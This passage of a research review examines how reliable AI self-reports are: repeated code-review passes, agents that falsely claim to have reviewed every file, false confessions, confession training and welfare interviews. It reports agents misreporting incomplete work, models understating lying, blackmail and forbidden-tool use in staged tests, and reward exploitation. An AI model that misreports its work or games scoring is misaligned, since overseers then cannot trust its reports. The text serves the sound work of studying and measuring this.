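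A further model call can do some of this sorting. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested automated reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each one ten times independently and merged the ten reports into one. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Judging from the published scores, precision hardly changed, at 16.9% before and about 17.1% after. Most of the improvement came from the first five reports.

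This is the strongest evidence that repeated passes need not lower precision. It does not show that asking for more in one conversation would work equally well, because the ten reviewers could not see each other's findings and the last call could discard some findings. About five in six findings were still wrong by the benchmark's standard, which counts only changes the project's developers had made.

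Combining every finding from repeated reviews tends to raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In Dong's study, one reading by an auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0% and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points to the share of defects caught, so the gains had slowed but not stopped. Pooling 20 readings by three groups of models raised detection to 48.2% and false alarms to 36.0%.

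A different model may notice different errors. In Song's later study, two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that combining two models' findings made code reviews worse overall, because the models mostly found the same bugs and the second added its own false alarms.

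Voting is the more cautious way to combine reviews. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, keeping only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews had made raised the F1 score from 0.376 to 0.393. Combining a first and second review without a vote had lowered it to between 0.263 and 0.303.

All these methods depend on the reviews differing. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), none of 20 repeated reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on a code change. With so few repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%. If newer reviewers are generally this consistent, repeating the same request will recover fewer missed problems, though it will also add fewer false findings.

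### Weighing false findings against missed ones

Scores such as F1 treat precision and recall as equally important, but users often need one more than the other. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that clinical AI tools are more dangerous when they leave facts out than when they state false ones. A doctor can check a false statement against the record it cites. To find an omission, the doctor would have to read the patient's whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

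All eight clinicians interviewed by Roberts and colleagues raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer brought them up. The article presents an argument and does not measure harm. Its authors say they know of no large study of how much damage omissions do, and they acknowledge that people often fail to check the sources a tool provides. False items are also hard to catch when there is no source, as when a model lists typical lease terms from its training.

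The choice can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose a further pass adds *n* items, of which *t* are true and new. Checking one item costs *c*, and missing a true one costs *L*. If the user checks every addition and always judges it correctly, the pass is worthwhile when

*tL* > *nc*, or equivalently *t* / *n* > *c* / *L*.

The left side of the second version is marginal precision. (The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, which is often small. Three runs of the medical system cost about five cents per question.)

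In *More Rounds, More Noise*, the first review produced 3.5 findings for each true one, and the second reviews produced between 15 and 20 for each new true one. If checking each finding costs $10, the first review is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than $35, and a second only if it costs more than about $150 to $200. A typo in a presentation would not justify a second review, but a missed deadline for ending a lease easily could.

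The errors left after a first pass may also be less serious. In *Cross-Context Review*, a single review in a new conversation found 40% of the critical planted errors but only 18% of the minor ones. *L* would then fall with each pass, along with marginal precision.

The second reviewer who saw only the text added 9.7 false findings for each new true one. A user who checked these findings but wrongly accepted one in ten of the false ones would end up with about one new false finding for every new true one.

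If nobody checks the items, each of the *f* false ones does its full damage, *F*, and the pass is worthwhile only when *tL* > *fF*. With the rates from the second reviews, a missed error would have to be 8 to 12 times as harmful as a false finding that someone acts on.

Such damage can go beyond wasted time. The medical system of Masimov and colleagues rewrote any claim it flagged. Its corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors in the final answers. In a lease audit, the equivalent would be a tenant paying for window insurance that the lease does not require.

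Marginal precision also depends on how many errors the material contains. Suppose Dong's eight readings kept the same detection and false-alarm rates in a collection of 1,000 programs. If 100 were defective, the auditor would flag 30 of them along with 144 correct programs, and 17% of its flags would be right. If 500 were defective, it would flag 150 of them and 80 correct programs, and 65% would be right. The same number of readings could therefore be worthwhile for a rough draft but not for a text that someone has already corrected.

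A user who checks each addition can measure marginal precision directly, and it will usually be lower on the next pass. In a ten-text pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise*, a third round lowered precision from 18% to 14% and found hardly any more of the planted errors. If checking 20 additions turns up only one real obligation, another pass is unlikely to be worthwhile unless missing an obligation is worse than doing about 20 checks.

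## Asking an agent what it did

A property company might give an agent 100 leases to review, then ask how many it read and whether it broke any instructions. The agent can normally find the answers in its transcript, and an auditor can check its report against the same transcript. If the agent opened 80 leases but reports 100, it is overclaiming, which means reporting work it did not do. It could also make a false confession, such as admitting to deleting a file it never touched. Both errors add fabricated items to a total, although overclaiming makes the work look better than it was and a false confession makes it look worse.

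### Checking a claimed review against the tool log

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models carry out five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each review covered 100 to 519 files, and the prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their work. Even the largest collection took up only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, so those models did not need to skip files for lack of space.

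Before the runs, the researchers identified lines of text that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This test is lenient because one line of a long file is enough, but a file name in a directory listing does not count. A judge model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. The judge recorded whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted that its review was incomplete, or failed to mention this.

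Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The percentages in the table are shares of those incomplete reviews:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
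| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
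| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

(Gemini refused the three code reviews.) Grok usually didn't mention the gap, so its low rate of false claims is not a sign of candour. The two failures affect someone collecting numbers differently, because a false claim puts a wrong figure in the report, while an omission leaves the reader to assume one.

The tool log shows what text reached the model, but not what the model did with it. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model had restated the faulty step in corrected form without noting the change. It also reported that every step came with a justification, although the faulty one had none. These reports described the proof the model would have expected, much as a model might add a repainting duty to its account of a lease because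 leases often contain one. Counting the files the model read would not reveal this kind of error.

### What raised and lowered overclaiming

Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to the main session. Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs across six of the models, requiring delegation in half and forbidding it in the other half. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Agents falsely claimed a full review in 34.5% of all runs without delegation and 16.3% of all runs with it.

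Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the share that misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The reviews that stayed incomplete despite delegation may have been harder, so the two shares are not quite comparable. Across all 600 runs, misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 when delegation was required.

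More capable models were no more likely than weaker ones in the same family to report that their reviews were incomplete. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so one or two overlooked files can't explain most of these claims.

Each collection contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users had a warning.

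Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish the job, because a grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims completeness. Alternatively, models may have always finished the work they reported on in training, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The researchers tested neither explanation. OpenAI had earlier reported reducing such false claims, which its o3 model was prone to, by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

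These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they tuned the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus. They asked no follow-up questions, so it is unknown how many agents would have corrected themselves if asked "Did you skip any files?" To answer correctly, an agent has to notice which files are missing from its own record, and models are generally worse at spotting missing items than added ones.

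### Complaints in real coding sessions

Smyth and colleagues also cite a finding from everyday use that inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of "misalignment episodes" in 20,574 coding sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model search the sessions for moments when a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. They kept 16,118 such episodes after a second check, and the 22.58% is a share of those episodes, not of the sessions.

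That makes about 3,640 episodes, so the problem appeared in at most 18% of the sessions. In a typical case, the agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was untrue. The method can find only false reports that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. It also does not count accurate reports, so it cannot show how often agents' statements about their work are wrong.

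Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line programs separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group.

### Confessions to things that never happened

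Agents can also err against themselves. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found false confessions while testing lie detectors. They needed questions that a model with a hidden trait would answer differently from an ordinary one, and they put the same questions to ordinary models for comparison. Four of the traits were making up citations on purpose, avoiding answers that could harm animals, flattering Anthropic researchers and promoting itself over rival models. None of the models in this table had training to behave in these ways:

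| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up citations | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Animal welfare | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Flattering researchers | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Self-promotion | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Llama-3.3-70B confessed falsely on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each trait, and the Qwen models on 0% to 2.5%. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and the low Qwen rates suggest that false confession is not inherent to language models. The rates are rough because there were only 40 questions per trait. The standard for judging a confession false is also weaker than a tool log, because a model can have a tendency that nobody trained into it.

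The wording of a question could change the answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave four conflicting answers: that it had learned to underperform *only* on a certain programming test, only on a set of arithmetic problems, only on security exercises, and that it underperformed on all tasks. At most one could be true, but an auditor who counted admissions would have recorded four faults. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions on the same eleven questions.

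A model can also supply details of a fault it does not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison model that had no implanted flaw but "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals. The paper attributes most of these details to the question. Similarly, a model reviewing a lease might find a duty to insure the windows after the user asks about insurance.

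A model that makes false confessions may still deny real faults. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers. It denied doing this on eight of eleven relevant questions, yet said yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world. When models describe their general tendencies, they may understate more often than they overstate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models mostly play down their harmful behaviour.

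### From a false-confession rate to a growing count

Repeated questioning could turn even a modest rate of false confession into a large total. Suppose an agent broke one rule and admitted it, and the auditor then asks "Did you break any other rule?" *m* times. If each question has a probability *q* of producing a false confession, the expected number of invented breaches is *mq*, and the probability of at least one is

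1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

Llama-3.3-70B confessed falsely on 31 of the 160 questions about the four traits, or 19.4%. At that rate, ten further questions would add an average of 1.9 invented breaches, with an 88% chance of at least one. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 2.5%, ten questions would add 0.25 on average, with a 22% chance of at least one.

This is an inference from single questions, because Cooney and colleagues used a fixed list and did not press for further confessions. The true rate for an agent could be much lower, since an agent can look up its actions in the transcript, whereas a model has no comparable record of its traits. An agent that has said "no" twice may also keep saying no. An open question requires the agent to name a breach, which may be harder than agreeing to one, though its instructions contain many rules to choose from. But the word "other" implies that the agent has already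 broken a rule, and each confession stays in the context and could make the next more likely.

### Reports that were almost always right

Agents can report very accurately under the right conditions. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), nine models tried to complete 341 proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. The model was supposed to end each run by reporting the problem as "solved" or "unsolved". A separate program then checked the proof in a fresh copy of the workspace.

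Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 (99.7%) were correct. The other ten claimed success without a valid proof. Another 100 runs ended without a recorded report, 98 of them by Claude Fable 5.

The overall accuracy is partly due to the many successful runs, in which "solved" was the right answer. The failed runs are a stricter test. At least 1,269 of the 1,369 failed runs had a report, so models falsely claimed success in at most 0.8% of the reports on failed runs. False claims were far more common in the file reviews, even though four of the models took part in both studies. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete reviews, but never falsely claimed a proof in its 130 failed attempts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 64% and one of 189.

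The models were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the reporting. In the proof task, the agent could run a build tool that compiled its work and showed any errors. The result covered the whole proof, and the agent only had to report it. In the file reviews, no tool showed the agent that 20 files remained. The proof task also had a precise definition of success, and "unsolved" was one of the two answers the agent could give. Arnal and colleagues did not test which of these features mattered. They removed the build tool in some runs, but for those runs they give only the number of problems solved, not the accuracy of the reports.

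The benchmark also contains something close to a follow-up prompt. Some models gave up early, so if one reported "unsolved" before using 10% of its budget, the software normally rejected the report and told the model that it had "not worked hard enough" and should continue. This message is much blunter than "Did you forget anything?", and the software sent it whether or not the model had any chance of finding a proof.

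This happened in 835 runs, 118 of which then produced a valid proof. The whole benchmark had only ten false claims of success, so at least 92% of the successes claimed after such a push were real. Marginal precision was usually far lower for the lists and reviews described earlier. The models here could test each new attempt before reporting it, and in most runs that still had no proof, they reported failure again. Continuing did not help Claude Opus 4.8, which had to do so in 134 runs and solved none of them.

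### Self-reports in search loops

In other automated systems, a model has to judge its own work without such a test. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, used a word game in which players look for a hidden word. After each guess, the game ranks the guess by its similarity to the hidden word, which has rank 1. Three small models proposed words over many rounds and, with each proposal, estimated the probability that the word would rank in the top 100.

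The models made 12,249 such reports, of which the researchers could grade 11,976. In the main search runs, the estimates were far too high:

| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 word | Actual share in the top 100 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 times |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 times |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 times |

In one case the hidden word was "fever", and the model gave its proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but the best rank it achieved was 5,053. These reports are forecasts, so they show what happens when someone asks for a number before the evidence exists. They are not evidence that an agent would misreport results it had already seen. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because the models tended to give better proposals higher probabilities. Gemma was the best at this but had the worst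 overall calibration.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that repeatedly revised its work and then reported whether each change was an improvement. Simulated users outside the agent's control provided the actual measure of improvement. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although the measure had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them, so its claims gave no information about which changes had worked. When the system relied on the agent's judgments, it kept accepting harmful changes and ended up 19% below its best result.

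A separate judge model did not solve the problem, even though it could read all the work and the record of changes. Of the rounds it accepted, 44% had made the results worse. On another task, where the work showed whether it had succeeded, the judge made no such errors. This was a pilot with one agent, but it fits the mathematics benchmark, where agents could also see whether they had succeeded. Access to evidence is not always enough, though. In the file reviews, agents had their own tool calls in the context and still reported complete reviews.

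### Training models to confess

A different approach is to train models to report their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a further message asks it for a confession, which must list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties.

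During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn another for reporting that it cheated. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

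The confession format should produce less acquiescence than asking "What did you do wrong?", because the model starts from a list of its instructions and can answer "fully complied" for each one. However, the scoring model often has no independent proof of what happened, so training works only if an honest account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. OpenAI considers this likely and found some support for it. When researchers deliberately used a weak, easily fooled scoring model, the main answers got worse, but the confessions became more accurate.

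OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. It defines this as the probability that the model breaks an instruction *and* does not confess, so the rate seems to be a share of all runs, not just those with a violation. If so, a model that broke an instruction in half the runs would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, and one that broke an instruction in a tenth of the runs would have failed to confess 44%.

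The tests recorded false confessions, but the announcement doesn't give their rate. It attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion. The missing rate could matter more to an auditor than the 4.4%, because violations may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 sessions and always admits it. If it also confesses falsely in 2.5% of the other 980 sessions, the auditor will receive about 25 false confessions and 20 true ones.

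OpenAI researchers followed this up in January 2026 with *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues), which examines the effect of the training more closely and makes a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's reasoning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment suggesting that admissions learned on simple questions carry over to more serious ones. Models that learned to admit factual mistakes then also admitted to hidden objectives. The paper's summary of the experiment does not cover whether false confessions increased too, which would be worth checking in any training that rewards admissions.

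Some models can recognise their own false answers without such training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models whose training leads them to give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. When asked to classify their own responses, these models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. The task is fairly close to a follow-up prompt, since it concerns an answer the model has just given. But the researchers had picked the questions that one of the models answered least accurately, so the test included relatively few accurate answers that a model could wrongly call false.

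## Surveys and interviews of models about themselves

Researchers and developers ask models how content they are, how often users have been rude to them and how often they give in to an insistent user, and often want the answer as a number. They use the results in personality research, in safety testing and in assessments of whether AI systems have a welfare that people should take into account. These answers are harder to check than an agent's claim to have read 100 leases, which an auditor can compare with its tool log. Logs can't show how content a model is, and few people have the records to check how often users are rude to it or how often it gives in.

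### Questions about past experiences

Suppose a survey asks a chatbot, "In how many of your last 100 conversations did the user insult you?" and it answers "about 12". A receptionist could answer a similar question by remembering some incidents and estimating the rest. The chatbot has no record of those conversations unless the product copied notes from them into its context.

The figure may come from training material, which includes many descriptions of how people treat chatbots, and from the question, which implies that insults happen. If the interviewer then asks "Were there any others?", the model has no further record to search, so any increase would be a response to the follow-up.

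In her introduction to an interview with Robert Long, the founder of the research organisation Eleos AI, Luisa Rodriguez writes that Claude sometimes reports loneliness between conversations. The model does no processing for a user after a conversation ends, so no log could record this loneliness, and the reports are not memories of waiting.

Questions about general tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to users, run into a similar problem. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that each run of a model contains the process that produces one answer, but does not represent a rate across many situations. That rate exists only as a consequence of the parameters, and ordinary training does not reward a model for tracking it. Measuring how often a model gives in requires running it many times and counting.

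### Ratings of happiness, interest and focus

Present states look like a better subject for self-report, because a model that has such a state has it when asked. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether models' ratings track their internal activity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models (1 to 27 billion parameters), with another model playing the user. After every reply, they asked the tested model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and asked for separate ratings of interest, focus and impulsivity.

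They compared the ratings with probes, which are readings of a network's internal activity. To build the happiness probe, they had a model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. The difference between the average activity in the two cases, adjusted for how much each value normally varies, gives a direction *v*. The probe score is then

*s* = *h* · *v*

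where *h* is the activity at a given point in the text. A higher score means that the activity looks more like that of the "happy" answers. As a check, the researchers pushed the models' activity in each direction, and a judge model could tell which replies they had pushed towards the named state more often than chance.

For the rating, they did not use the single digit a model would print. They used the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability *p*(*k*) that the model gave to each:

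rating = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*), for *k* from 0 to 9

A model that gave 60% probability to "6" and 40% to "7" would have a rating of 6.4, so the method can detect changes of less than a point.

Over the ten turns, average ratings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points for all four states, while probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Impulsivity was the only state for which both measures rose.

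The ratings rose because the conversation moved on, not because the same question was asked ten times. The researchers left each question and rating out of the conversation that followed, so the model had no record of them. In an ordinary survey, earlier ratings stay in the context, where they might lead a model to give consistent ratings or to report some change. This experiment did not test for either effect.

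A single question did affect the model's probe scores, though. Martorell and Bianchi compared the model's activity at the start of its answer to the rating question with that at the start of its next ordinary reply, and the probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as far, so the shift does not depend on mentioning feelings. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, which fell to 0.12 when the rating question replaced the user's next message.

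The ratings mostly reflected the activity after this shift. Where a rating and its probe were positively and significantly related, the probe score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the score after it explained 13.6%. Pushing the activity along the probe directions changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so they carried some information about the activity. But they were a weak measure of the state before the question, which is what an interviewer wants to know about.

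The ratings also did not clearly distinguish one state from another, or the model's state from the user's. The rating was more closely related to the probe for that state than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. A model's rating of itself was related almost as closely to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". The answer to a question about how happy the model is may therefore reflect something like the general mood of the conversation.

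Larger models did no better at matching the earlier state, although the largest was still far smaller than the leading commercial models. The study used one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before answering. The probes may also detect the emotion a model expresses in its text rather than an underlying state. Even so, ratings that don't match the tone of the model's last reply are poor evidence about any underlying state.

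### Therapy-style interviews

Longer interviews give a model more room to develop a story about itself. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked open questions from a list for human therapists, on subjects such as early experiences and self-criticism, and then gave the models standard psychological questionnaires. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal, though no prompt had suggested this. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

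One of the questionnaires was the GAD-7, an anxiety test that asks people how often they have had each of seven symptoms. Each answer is worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 21. In people, a score of 10 to 14 counts as moderate anxiety and 15 or more as severe. The researchers adapted questions that assume a human life, for example by changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". A model has no access to those interactions, so its score cannot be a count of anything that happened in them.

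The scores depended on whether the model saw one question at a time or the whole questionnaire at once:

| Version | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, while Gemini often recognised it but still reported symptoms. Each combination has only one score, so some of the differences may be chance. But ChatGPT's score also dropped on a test of worry, where its Extended Thinking mode scored the maximum of 80 when it saw one question at a time and the minimum of 16 when it saw them all at once.

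Asking one question at a time is closer to a series of follow-up prompts, but each of these questions named a new symptom and let the model answer "not at all". The higher scores therefore show that the format matters, but they don't show that the models invented symptoms to satisfy a request for more.

The interviewer's manner made an even larger difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 25 sessions in each of four styles and ended every session with the same seven questions, one at a time:

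| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Reflected and reframed each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declined to engage with feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

(One session in the last group gave no numbers.) If half the interviewers in a survey were warm and half neutral, the average would be about 6.6, or mild anxiety. That would describe neither group, since the warm sessions averaged twice that and the neutral ones almost zero.

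The models correctly named the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognising it does not always lead to healthy answers. But the researchers tested recognition at the end of each session, and a model may have recognised the questionnaire only after several questions.

The warm interviewers may have influenced the scores directly, by treating the model as someone with feelings. They may also have influenced them indirectly, because models in those sessions had written far more about shame and worry before the questionnaire. A model that has just described its fears may report anxiety because that fits its earlier text.

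In a third experiment, Khadangi and colleagues tested the effect of earlier answers on responses to the open questions, but not on the anxiety scores. They counted how many of eleven themes, such as shame, vigilance and fear of replacement, appeared in each answer. They kept the conversation history in half of the 200 sessions and asked each question in a new conversation in the other half.

Removing the history made little difference overall. Sessions with the history scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of these themes, with a plausible range from 0.15 lower to 0.41 higher. The first answer already contained an average of 2.33 themes in both groups, which counts against the idea that the stories come purely from answers building on one another over a long conversation.

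Earlier answers still had some influence. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per answer with the conversation history and fell by 0.037 per answer without it. By the eleventh open question, answers without the history contained only 75% as many themes as answers with it. An average over a whole session can therefore hide growth that would matter to someone who keeps asking. On the eleventh question, the effect was large for ChatGPT and Grok and small for Gemini.

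Correcting a model partway through did not clearly help. In one group, the interviewer told the model that its emotional account was wrong and gave it a technical one, but the number of themes did not fall. The correction itself mentioned ideas such as punishment and training, which may have led the model to keep bringing them up. In another group, the interviewer told the model not to treat its earlier descriptions as memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh. Themes per answer then fell by 0.67, mostly because of Gemini, but the difference from uncorrected sessions over the whole interview was too uncertain to establish an effect.

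Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable tendency to centre their self-descriptions on training, evaluation and constraint, and that the interviewer's manner determines how emotional the descriptions sound. They do not claim that the models suffer. The themes also appeared in a mock performance review, although a review itself raises the subject of evaluation.

### Models that understate their own behaviour

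Self-reports can also be too low. *Strangers to Themselves* compared twelve models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine tests. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer after the model had given the right one. The researchers measured how often each model gave in, then described the situation to it and asked, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" They asked the same question about capable AI agents in general.

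Across all nine tests, the models' predictions about themselves averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. Six of the tests covered behaviour that would be harmful or discreditable. The table shows by how many points the predictions differed from what the models did:

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | −8 | +5 |
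| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts in staged scenarios | −33 | −17 |

On these six tests, asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the models' answers by 15 points on average. Most of the answers about agents in general were also too low, so the first-person wording was not the only cause of the underestimates. In the test that gave extra points for a wrong answer, the models' predictions about themselves were nearly right on average, but their predictions about other agents were far too high.

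One explanation is that "Would you do this?" can sound like a request for a rule, to which the natural reply is "never", while a question about agents in general sounds more like a request for a frequency. In a comparison of wordings on six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about a typical assistant.

The answers also fell when the description made the behaviour sound worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% for the extra-points test when the question described it loosely. After the researchers explained that the test counted how often a model chose the wrong answer for points, it predicted zero. An interviewer could therefore have obtained either number for the same behaviour.

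If models knew their own rates and were hiding them, a more discreet question might bring them out. The researchers tried a list experiment, which survey researchers use for subjects that people are reluctant to discuss. One group of respondents sees a list of harmless behaviours and says only how many apply to them. Another group sees the same list with a sensitive behaviour added. Nobody has to say which items apply, and the estimated rate of the sensitive behaviour is

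average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages were 2.4 and 2.1, for example, about 30% of respondents would have the sensitive behaviour.

The list experiment produced nothing useful with language models. The researchers ran it on the six smaller models and four of the tests, with 100 runs for each situation. The correlation between its estimates and the models' real behaviour was 0.00, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.10. This suggests that the models had no better knowledge to reveal, at least about which situations would lead them astray. The correlation does not show whether the estimates were higher on average than the direct answers. The evidence that models understate their behaviour comes from comparing direct answers with measured rates, not from the list experiment.

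The direct answers did little better, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing a model records of its own behaviour in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model reading the same records reached 0.28. The improvement came from the information in the records, and models had no advantage in reading their own.

Models sometimes overestimate their own behavior instead of underestimating it. When the researchers showed them the exact test material, the models overestimated how often they would lie under pressure by 15 points. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives another example, chosen to illustrate a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code for a small task would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but it used one in only one of five attempts. It called this the standard approach, so it seems to have described how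 programmers usually solve the problem. The false confessions of some older models also made them look worse than they were. An analyst therefore can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Suggestibility in welfare interviews

Some developers now interview models about their welfare before releasing them. Anthropic first did so with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, as described in their system card (2025). A separate assessment by Eleos AI found Opus 4 highly suggestible, according to an article in Participatory Mind. The model confidently denied being sentient in some interviews and entertained the possibility in others. NYU's announcement of a discussion of the results (2025) noted that both organisations stressed that the evidence "should not be taken at face value".

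The text before a question can almost completely determine a model's answer. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that first told models to do things such as "focus on focus itself" and then asked whether they had any subjective experience. GPT, Claude and Gemini models often said that they did, but they nearly always denied it after the comparison prompts. According to the LessWrong post *claude and performative uncertainty*, the share of answers reporting experience rose from between 0% and 2% to 100% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A survey counting models that claim to be conscious could therefore have included or excluded both of them, depending on the preceding prompt.

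When the researchers suppressed internal features of Llama-3.3-70B that they associated with deception and role-play, the model became more likely to say it was conscious. This result makes it less certain that such claims are role-play, but it doesn't show that they are true.

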